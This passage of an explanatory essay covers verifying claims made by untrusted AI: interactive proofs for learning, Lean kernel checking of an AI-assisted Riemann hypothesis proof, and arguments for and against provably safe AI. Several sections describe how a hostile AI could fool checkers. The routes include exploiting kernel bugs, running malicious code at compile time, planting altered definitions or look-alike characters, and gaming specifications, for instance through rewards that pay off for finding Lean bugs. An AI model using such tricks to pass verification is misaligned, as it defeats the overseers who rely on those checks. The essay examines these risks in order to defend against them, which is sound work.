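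Suppose there are *d* hospitals, each with its own cutoff. Learning all the cutoffs takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that checking them takes only about √*d*, for a fixed ε and δ. For 10,000 hospitals, √*d* is 100. The seller describes two groups of patients for each hospital, as above, and says how common each group is. The buyer tests whether the whole sample looks as if it came from the distribution the seller described, instead of estimating every percentage separately. One clue is how often two patients fall into the same group, which starts to happen after about √*d* examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows a close and more general relationship between this kind of test and PAC verification.

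The original protocol only guaranteed an error of at most 2*L*(*H*) + ε, but Shafer describes a later version without the factor of 2. Mutreja and Shafer proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2022) that the verifier generally needs at least about √*d* examples, where *d* is the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. An exception is when a given input always has the same label, which isn't true of a medical reading that both ill and healthy patients can have. In that case, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), a prover with unlimited computing power can convince the verifier with only about 1/ε examples for a broad class of rules, whatever the value of *d*.

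For some classes of rules, checking a rule is no easier than learning one. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class with about *d*² possible inputs, in which every rule labels half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. If the correct label is always 1, each rule is wrong on half of the inputs, and the best rule is wrong on those that come up least often. To judge a rule, the verifier must find out which inputs are rare, which takes about *d* examples whatever the prover says. Learning a good rule takes about as many, ignoring logarithmic factors.

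In other cases, the verifier can use data that is easier to collect instead of using less data. Suppose the prover can run an experiment on any input it likes, while the verifier only has results for random inputs. The verifier asks the prover for the results of many experiments, chosen so that it already knows a random subset of the results. The prover can't tell which results the verifier knows, so it risks being caught whenever it lies. Goldwasser and colleagues used this method for a large class of functions that includes many decision trees. Researchers believe this class is hard to learn from random examples alone.

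### What models can now prove

Recent work has extended these methods to other statistical claims. In 2025 Miranda Christ, Daniel Reichman and Shafer published protocols for verifying strategies in games. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) studies certificates that anyone can check, for algorithms that use only averages over the data. It also proves that for some classes, the verifier needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with √*d*.

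*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) observes that most research on verifiable machine learning has proved that a computation was done correctly, but not anything about the model's quality. Its protocol covers statistical claims about a model, even when the buyer and seller get different results on the same input. The model does not have to learn to write proofs, because its owner can produce them with a limited number of evaluations. The paper also has a protocol for checking whether a model's probability estimates are consistent with each other. This would catch a forecast that gives rain a 30% chance and rain with thunder a 40% chance, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

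For individual answers, people have trained models to produce certificates, or used them to search for answers that a program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming:

| Task | What the model supplies | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a greatest common divisor | The answer and two coefficients | It does a few steps of arithmetic |
| Prove a theorem | A formal proof in a language such as Lean | It checks every step against fixed rules |
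| Solve an olympiad geometry problem | A formal geometric proof | It checks every step against fixed rules |
| Improve on a known mathematical construction | A program that builds a better one | It runs the program and scores the result |

So far, self-proving models have needed separate training for each verifier. Paradise would like a single model that could read the description of any verifier in some large class and convince it, but nobody has yet shown how to train a model that is guaranteed to do this. Another approach is to express many kinds of question in one formal language, so that the same small checker can verify all the answers. Paradise is working with Thomas Bourgeat on specialised languages of this kind, based on Lean.

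## Machine-checked mathematics

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. This means you can trust a proof that nobody has read, even if an untrusted AI wrote it. In November 2026, mathematicians used Lean to confirm a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release.

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it, which works badly for very long proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that you cannot stack equal spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then decided to have a computer check it. That project lasted from 2003 to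 2014 because people had to write out every step in a formal language.

### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a claim is a *type*, and a proof of the claim is an object of that type, called a *proof term*. The part of Lean that checks proof terms is the *kernel*. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, give a short example. It proves that if "*p* and *q*" is true, then so is "*q* and *p*":

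```
theorem and_swap (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It promises that, given any proof *h* of "*p* and *q*", the theorem will produce a proof of "*q* and *p*". The second line is the proof term, which the kernel checks as follows:

1. Since *h* proves "*p* and *q*", `h.right` is a proof of *q* and `h.left` is a proof of *p*.
2. `And.intro` takes proofs of two claims and combines them, in that order, into a proof of both. Here it gives a proof of "*q* and *p*".
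3. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

If the second line had been `And.intro h.left h.right`, it would have proved "*p* and *q*", and the kernel would have rejected it.

People seldom write long proofs this way. They use *tactics*, programs that search for the steps and assemble the proof term. An AI can also write the tactics or the term itself. Neither the tactics nor the AI has to be reliable, because the kernel checks the finished term. The proof term is a witness, and the kernel is the verifier. Lean's official kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 2,000 times as long as the program that checks it.

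The kernel accepts a few claims without proof, called *axioms*. Lean has three standard ones:

- Two claims that imply each other are equal.
- If you decide to treat certain objects as the same, they become equal. For example, you can build the whole numbers from pairs, where (5, 3) and (4, 2) both stand for 2.
- If a type has any elements, you can pick one without specifying which.

Mathematicians routinely use these principles. A reader who trusts the kernel, the axioms and the statement does not need to trust anything else in the proof.

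### A proof nobody can read

The *zeta function* is ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + … when the real part of the complex number *s* is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other *s* except 1. It equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that the real part of *s* is 1/2 at all its other zeros. Christiano used this hypothesis as his example of something to ask a genie for. If true, it would limit how far the prime numbers can deviate from their average distribution.

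On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude in about six weeks. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading the Lean code at one line a second without a break would take 201 days. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and he does not yet understand all of the proof.

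The next day, the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. In a joint statement quoted by Mint (2026), they expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks. A proof written for human readers takes much longer to check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

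### The checks

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? The joint statement covers the same four points.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group and recommends the strictest checks for cases such as "unaligned AI".

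The first check was recompilation, because a proof might compile only on its author's computer if a file is missing or the software has been altered. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and got the same proof file. One of these rebuilds, on a machine with no network connection, reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the file exactly, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

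Code that compiles may still prove the wrong statement. Rute (2025) gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign (for instance, to mean multiplication) so that "1 + 0 = 0" passes the usual checks. To rule out such tricks, a user can write the desired statement in a separate, trusted file. A program called *comparator* then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

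For the Riemann hypothesis, the trusted statement was a one-line definition already in Mathlib. It states that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording. Two comparison tools confirmed that the library proves this statement and four others.

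An author can also cheat by assuming what the proof should establish. Lean lets authors mark a gap with `sorry` and fill it in later, and it lets them declare new axioms. Someone who declared the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those used by earlier theorems. Alpöge's five main theorems rely only on the three standard axioms.

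The source files could also attack the checker, because Lean is a general programming language and a file can run code while it compiles. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code in a Lean project could spoil the verification or destroy files. Such code could also change what the word "theorem" does. Comparator therefore compiles the files in a sealed-off environment and exports a plain list of definitions and proof terms. The list is *inert*, meaning nothing in it can run. Comparator then checks the list outside the sealed environment.

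A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, so the communities used several kernels written by different people. The nanoda kernel accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads. The lean4lean kernel accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps. Lean's official kernel accepted every file individually, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that it was still rechecking the full export on November 22.

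The joint statement notes that two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Con-leche took only 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Such a soundness proof still needs assumptions, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system as powerful as Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency. The known argument that Lean's logic is consistent assumes ordinary set theory plus infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are extremely large sets. Most set theorists consider this safe. The compiler must also translate the checker correctly, and the chip must run it correctly.

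### Bugs in the kernel

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes machine checking as having one computer mark another's homework. This is less circular than it sounds because the two programs are very different. Claude is a statistical model that can be wrong about anything, while a kernel is a short program that applies fixed rules regardless of how persuasive a proof is. The more serious worry is that a clever prover could find a mistake in those rules or in the code that applies them.

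On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, but nobody had proved it. Kumar knew that the disproof was false and was promoting a company that uses a different checker.

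The file exploited two unrelated bugs, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in a report excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, so Kumar's file could put an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug let this expression through. The official kernel's bug was enough to prove "false", and in Lean a proof of "false" lets you prove anything. Comparator did not protect users who relied on the official kernel, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report, and nanoda's bug was already fixed.

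Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running code alongside the kernel, so an inert export blocked the attack.

A second kernel protects very well against accidental errors, because two programs rarely make the same mistake on the same proof. It protects less well against a prover that searches for an invalid proof both will accept. Such a prover must find a bug in every kernel and exploit them all in a single file. The Lean Kernel Arena tests more than a dozen kernels, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and TeX. But they are not all fully independent. In July, Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

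Some critics would prefer a kernel that does less and so has fewer places for bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* makes this point about the Collatz bug, but acknowledges that other proof assistants have had similar bugs.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas, on whether a worse case will occur within a year, in which an AI-written proof of a significant result passes comparator and experts take at least 48 hours to recognise that it is flawed. Max expects this to happen. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards them for finding a bug in Lean.

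Thomas also expects more bugs, but he thinks experts would catch the fake sooner. Every such proof has to pass through the inert export, which experts can examine safely in many ways. For example, Lean immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz file when it is written as ordinary source code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, such as the Riemann proof. For that proof, the checkers with soundness proofs are much better evidence than any amount of reading.

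### A statement that means less than it seems

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what its readers think. Freer and Subramanian give an example involving derivatives, which measure how steep a curve is. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the derivative to 0 wherever it doesn't exist. Mathlib can therefore state, without exceptions, that the derivative of *x*<sup>*p*</sup> is *px*<sup>*p*−1</sup>. When *p* = 1/2 and *x* = 0, both sides equal 0 in Mathlib. A reader could wrongly conclude that the graph of √*x* is flat at 0, where it is vertical.

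The zeta function raises the same issue, because ζ(1) is undefined but Mathlib has to assign it a value. The formal Riemann hypothesis excludes *s* = 1, so this choice cannot affect the statement.

A hostile author could create such gaps deliberately. *Adversarial inputs* describes how they could change a definition deep in the library, where no referee is likely to look, or hide the change with characters that look alike. The kernel would correctly accept the resulting theorem, but readers would misunderstand it.

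An error in the definition is unlikely for the Riemann hypothesis, since the definition is short and other people wrote it. Loeffler and Stoll also used the same body of theory to prove a classical theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if their definitions were badly wrong. Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's result could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. None of this evidence would exist for a new theorem with definitions that an AI wrote for it. Max and Thomas recommend treating definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms.

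Readers can also overestimate what a correct statement covers. Alpöge's library proves a generalised version of the hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, a family related to the zeta function. As unwire.hk notes, the proof does not cover the broader versions that mathematicians have proposed for other functions.

### Certainty without understanding

The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, describes proofs as a source of both certainty and understanding. A kernel provides only certainty, and the lack of understanding is a loss because the ideas in a proof are often more useful than the theorem. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics.

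Still, people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test for prime numbers that never gives a wrong answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A later version takes about four million rounds of simple arithmetic to determine whether a 617-digit number is prime. Alpöge's proof establishes the hypothesis, so anyone can now rely on the test without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

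Understanding may also come after a proof has been checked. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked volunteers to check a proof of his that he still had slight doubts about. They verified and even simplified it in Lean without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). For the Riemann hypothesis, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has repeated the checks and written a draft guide to the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its $1 million prize for the problem require publication, a further wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, Techno-Science (2026) reports.

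Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can have an isolated checker verify the file without reading it themselves. But anyone who wants to learn the ideas has to study the file, which exposes them to anything the AI put in it.

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It published a formal proof and six papers for human readers, and the papers total about 465 pages. The conjecture states that any four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as a sphere also matches the sphere smoothly, without kinks. Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford University, whose work the proof partly uses, said he was excited by its new ideas, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026).

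The Lean proof covers only the central claim that the conjecture is false, and it uses a different argument from the main paper. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证* points out that the Lean proof leaves out other results in the papers, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples. Mathematicians have to check those results by reading the papers.

### How this differs from a SNARK

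A Lean proof involves no secrets, random coins or problems that are assumed to be hard, so it is not cryptography. But it gives a weak verifier the same advantage. Alpöge and Claude needed six weeks to find their proof, while con-leche needed about three minutes to check it. The main differences from a SNARK are these:

| | Lean proof | SNARK |
|---|---|---|
| Can a false claim have an accepted proof? | No, if the logic and the checker are sound | Yes, but finding one should be infeasible |
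| What must the prover be unable to do? | Nothing | Break the underlying cryptography |
| Size | Grows with the argument (61.5 GB for the Riemann hypothesis) | Hundreds of bytes to hundreds of kilobytes |
| Time to check | Grows with the argument (3 to 28 minutes for the Riemann hypothesis) | Usually well under a second |

Lean's assumptions are better suited than those of SNARKs to a prover that is smarter than every cryptographer. The main risks with Lean are bugs and a misleading formal statement, and SNARKs share both. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a SNARK system that engineers had partly verified in Lean.

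The two methods also suit different claims. A SNARK shows that a particular computation ran correctly, while a Lean proof can cover infinitely many cases. Mathematicians had used computers to check about ten trillion zeros of the zeta function. A SNARK could have proved that these checks ran correctly, but the next zero might still have been an exception. To establish the Riemann hypothesis, a SNARK would have to prove that a program checked a complete formal proof, as the zero-knowledge systems for Lean do. The SNARK would be much smaller than 61.5 gigabytes, but anyone relying on it would depend on both its cryptography and Lean's logic.

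## Checking designs and reasoning

An AI could design software, machines and medicines, and supply each design with a formal proof that it is safe. A small checker could then confirm the proof without trusting the AI. But the product itself is safe only if four premises hold:

1. People can write the property they want as a *specification*, an exact formal statement of what the design must satisfy.
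2. The specification's model of the world is accurate.
3. A proof of usable size exists, and the prover can find it.
4. The thing people use is the thing the proof describes.

Each premise covers something different for a program, a chip, a drug and a successor AI, meaning a new AI system that an existing one designs:

| | Program | Chip | Drug | Successor AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Decompressing a compressed file returns the original | Every division gives the correctly rounded answer | Patients recover without serious harm | The AI does what people would want |
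| World model | The programming language and the processor | Transistors and memory cells | The human body | Everything the AI can affect, including people |
| Proof | Often feasible for small programs | Routine for many components | None known | None known for large neural networks |
| Thing in use | The file on the user's computer | The chip from the factory | The pills in the bottle | The weights and the hardware that runs them |

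### Programs

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most programs. seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the program, which is the core of an operating system, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a proven-correct compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

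Language models can now do much of this work. ImperialViolet describes a Lean program that decompresses Zstandard files. The program uses a table of states in which, for every symbol and every possible next state, exactly one of that symbol's states must lead to that next state. Several models proved this and three other properties of the table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to change some of the code to make it easier to reason about.

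Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a replacement for the compression library zlib, along with its proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original file. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Claude, which had no indication that the code was verified, tried 105 million inputs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified part.

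It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archives, which had no specification. A 156-byte file that lists its contents as several exabytes long makes that code run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. It uses 64-bit numbers, which wrap around at 2<sup>64</sup>, so a request for 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program can then write far past the end of that space. Lean-zip's proofs relied on the runtime working correctly.

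A compressor that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem about compression. So would one that hid its author's message in every compressed file and skipped the message when decompressing. The difference between what people specified and what they wanted is called the *specification gap*. More theorems can rule out particular unwanted programs, but a hostile AI can search for others that the specification still allows.

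Anthropic and the company Theorem have applied AI-written proofs to existing software. Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs. The project exposed hundreds of bugs, including an image decoder bug that takes an input of about 64 megabytes to trigger. The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs in a model of Linux, and only the properties stated in each specification.

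AI systems also do well on standard tests of this skill. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that its agent Aleph solved 94% of VeriSoftBench, a set of problems from real software, and all of another set, Verina. Large programs are harder. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler had no proof of correctness, and in February 2026 de Moura thought AI could not yet provide one.

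As proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications becomes a larger share of the work. As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone has to define how a program should behave before an AI can verify it, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong. For a full cryptographic protocol, people may have to read a thousand lines of Lean to confirm that the theorems mean what they should, according to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*.

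Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to look for 21 known bugs by writing informal correctness proofs. The model found 8 when it had to infer the rules that the code should follow, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. The difference probably overstates how much a specification helps, because telling the model which rule the code breaks also tells it where to look.

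A proof about source code must also hold for the program that runs. SampCert, which generates random noise to protect privacy in an Amazon service, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. A custom translator turns the Lean code into the program that Amazon runs, so users have to trust the translator too, according to slides from Lean. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving properties of the machine instructions. Another attempt to verify machine instructions, described on ImperialViolet, worked only for tiny functions.

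An untrusted AI could also target the proof checker. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug.

### Chips

Chip designers already use formal proofs, partly because mistakes in hardware are expensive to fix. In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. For example, it gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with the problem.

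Division is easy to specify but impossible to test completely. A pair of 64-bit inputs has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, so a computer that tested a billion billion pairs a second would need more than ten trillion years. In 2023, engineers reported proving a 64-bit division circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing.

The proof treats the circuit as a network of perfect switches, but real hardware can behave differently. Reading the same rows of a memory chip many thousands of times can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called *Rowhammer*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have used physical weaknesses in hardware to hack systems with formal proofs.

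The buyer also needs to know that the factory built the chip to the design covered by the proof. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson asks how anyone could confirm that a physical machine has the same wiring as the one in the proof, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects. An inspector might have to take the machine apart, and would then learn secrets that could help an attacker.

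As a partial remedy, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose chips with sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's secret keys (*Provably safe systems*, 2023). This could protect a chip after it leaves the factory, but the buyer would still have to trust the factory. The chip's security software can also fail. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers found a flaw in Caliptra, a design for the component that checks a chip's software. The flaw could let unverified software run.

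### Comparing warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a warhead, they want to confirm that the warhead is real, but the country will not let them see how it works. Slides from MIT list zero-knowledge projects on nuclear disarmament at Princeton and MIT from 2014. The Princeton method, devised by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, compares the object with a *template*, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. In simplified form, it works like this:

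1. Out of the inspector's sight, the host country prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors and gives each detector a starting count.
2. The inspector tosses a coin to decide which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object.
3. A source sends neutrons through both items, and the detectors add the neutrons that reach them to their starting counts.
4. The inspector accepts the object if every detector shows the same agreed total, apart from small random variations.

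Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and the template lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host starts that detector at 700. A real warhead of the same type also lets about 300 through, so the detector reads about 1,000. Since every other detector also reads about 1,000, the totals reveal nothing about the design.

If a fake lets 450 neutrons through, the detector reads 1,150. The host could start one detector at 550 to hide this, but it would have to guess which one the inspector will put behind the fake. If it guesses wrong, the detectors read 1,150 behind the fake and 850 behind the template. A cheating host therefore passes at most about half the time, and repeating the test with fresh detectors lowers its chances.

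The comparison can only show that the two objects affect neutrons in the same way. If the template is a fake, an identical fake will pass. The inspector could choose the template at random from missiles on active duty, assuming that a country would not rely on fakes for its defence. This is plausible, but no protocol can prove it. The inspector must also ensure that nobody can alter the detectors or swap the objects during the test. Researchers have tried the method on metal cubes, which is much easier than using it at a military site.

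A buyer could use reliable instruments to compare a chip with a trusted sample in much the same way. A match would show that the chips are alike in the ways the instruments measure, but the buyer would still need evidence that the sample was safe.

### Drugs

A drug company can measure whether its pills contain the intended molecule, but proving that the molecule is safe is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone. They suggest inferring those facts from data and making cautious allowances for what remains unknown.

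Dickson thinks models of this kind are far out of reach. His example is the effect of a new virus on the body, but the same difficulty applies to drugs. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and harm can take years to appear. Collecting the data to start such a simulation would also be difficult. Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

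A commenter on Dickson's post replied that supporters of formal proofs had asked for something narrower. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This needs a list of forbidden sequences and a way to recognise them, but no simulation of the body. It would be useful against known pathogens, but an AI that could design a new one would not be limited to the list.

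Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plans for AI with drug approval, in which a company must prove to regulators that a drug meets safety standards. But regulators rely on trials rather than mathematical proof. Trials can show that a harm is rare among similar patients without a detailed model of the body. They work less well against a hostile designer who knows how long a trial lasts and chooses a molecule that causes harm after it ends.

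### The case for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controlling AI systems more capable than people. They want powerful hardware to run only *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. AI could write the code and the proof, while people would control the specification and the checker. They mention a checker that is only 300 lines long. An AI cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, so the check does not depend on the AI's goals.

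Under this proposal, such checks would apply throughout society. Terrorists who wanted to make a virus, for example, would need to get past safety checks in the AI that designed it, the chips that ran the AI, the machine that made the DNA and the drones that spread the virus. The proposal would start with easier properties, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. This is relatively easy to specify, but an attacker could still get in without violating the specification by tricking an employee into revealing a password.

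The theoretical part of their argument uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of a formal theory. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated. This is correct in principle for an exactly described machine, but the shortest proof could be far too long to use, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that an attacker could find a flaw.

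Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides a proof or a quantitative limit on the probability of harm.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the possible methods for each part of its framework by how much safety they would give. World models range from none at all, through models fully audited by experts, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from occasional tests to proofs short enough for people to read. The paper argues that ordinary testing is too weak for dangerous systems.

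Their programme allows for an imperfect world model. Suppose a proof shows that the AI is safe whenever the model is right. Suppose also that each day, if the model has been right so far, it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The AI then stays safe for a year with probability at least 0.999<sup>365</sup>, or about 69%. Raising this to 99% would require a daily error probability below about one in 36,000. But a low average error rate is not enough if the AI chooses its own actions, because the plans that look best in a flawed model often exploit its flaws.

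Dalrymple and colleagues give two good replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI would need accurate predictions to reliably carry out a complicated plan to take over, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models are too. The second is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which are easier to criticise when written down. But even if the first reply is right, the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, which could give people a slightly different one. A program can check a proof quickly, but nobody has a comparable way to check that a world model leaves out nothing important.

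They also point to the history of bridges. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is strong evidence that explicit models make engineering safer, but weaker evidence for formal proofs, because engineers made most of this progress with approximate calculations and safety margins.

### The case against

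Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, but people want guarantees about the world. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proofs covered only bugs in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

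Claims about society are even harder to specify. A real photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post a reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. To prove that the reply will not misinform anyone, the developer would need an exact definition of misinformation and a model of every possible reader.

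In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers should design systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. He also argued that the known laws of physics cover everyday situations, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on those laws.

Another commenter answered with a problem that involves only software. Suppose you want to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends may look harmless. To specify the harm, you would need to describe every system the program might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered. Specifying what a program itself should do is much easier, and the successful proofs about compression and division all use specifications of that kind.

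Large neural networks also make the proof difficult. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool said that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for current verification tools. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid this problem by using AI to convert what a network has learned into ordinary code. The speaker doubted that ordinary code would match neural networks at the tasks they do best. If it doesn't, companies might keep using the networks.

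Yudkowsky had a different reason to doubt Christiano's plan in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* for getting a certifiably safe AI from a hostile one. He was thinking of proofs that an AI would keep its goals as it improved itself, starting from a fairly simple program written by well-meaning people. Such proofs would preserve the programmers' good intentions but could not establish that a finished AI from a hostile author had good intentions, which would require much stronger methods.

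Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. He argued that people would only need a formal language that could express what "friendly" means and in which such a proof existed. He acknowledged that this might be as hard as the original problem.

AI systems have since found proofs that nobody could have written by hand, which supports Christiano's point. But the specification is still the obstacle. Yudkowsky's proofs could start from a program people already had reason to trust and show that each change was safe. A hostile AI's design has no trusted starting point, so the specification would have to rule out every harmful design the AI could think of.

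*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) proposes that people use interactive proofs to check the first very capable AI, and that each generation of AI then check the next. This proposal has the same gap, because someone would first have to represent a property such as "safe" in a form that these proofs can handle. The paper calls its own argument weak because the field has no precise definition of safety.

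Some exact definitions are too strict to satisfy together. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, and proves that such a system cannot also meet the paper's strict definitions of trust and human-level ability. The result does not rule out narrower guarantees, such as a proof that an AI cannot use a particular machine without permission.

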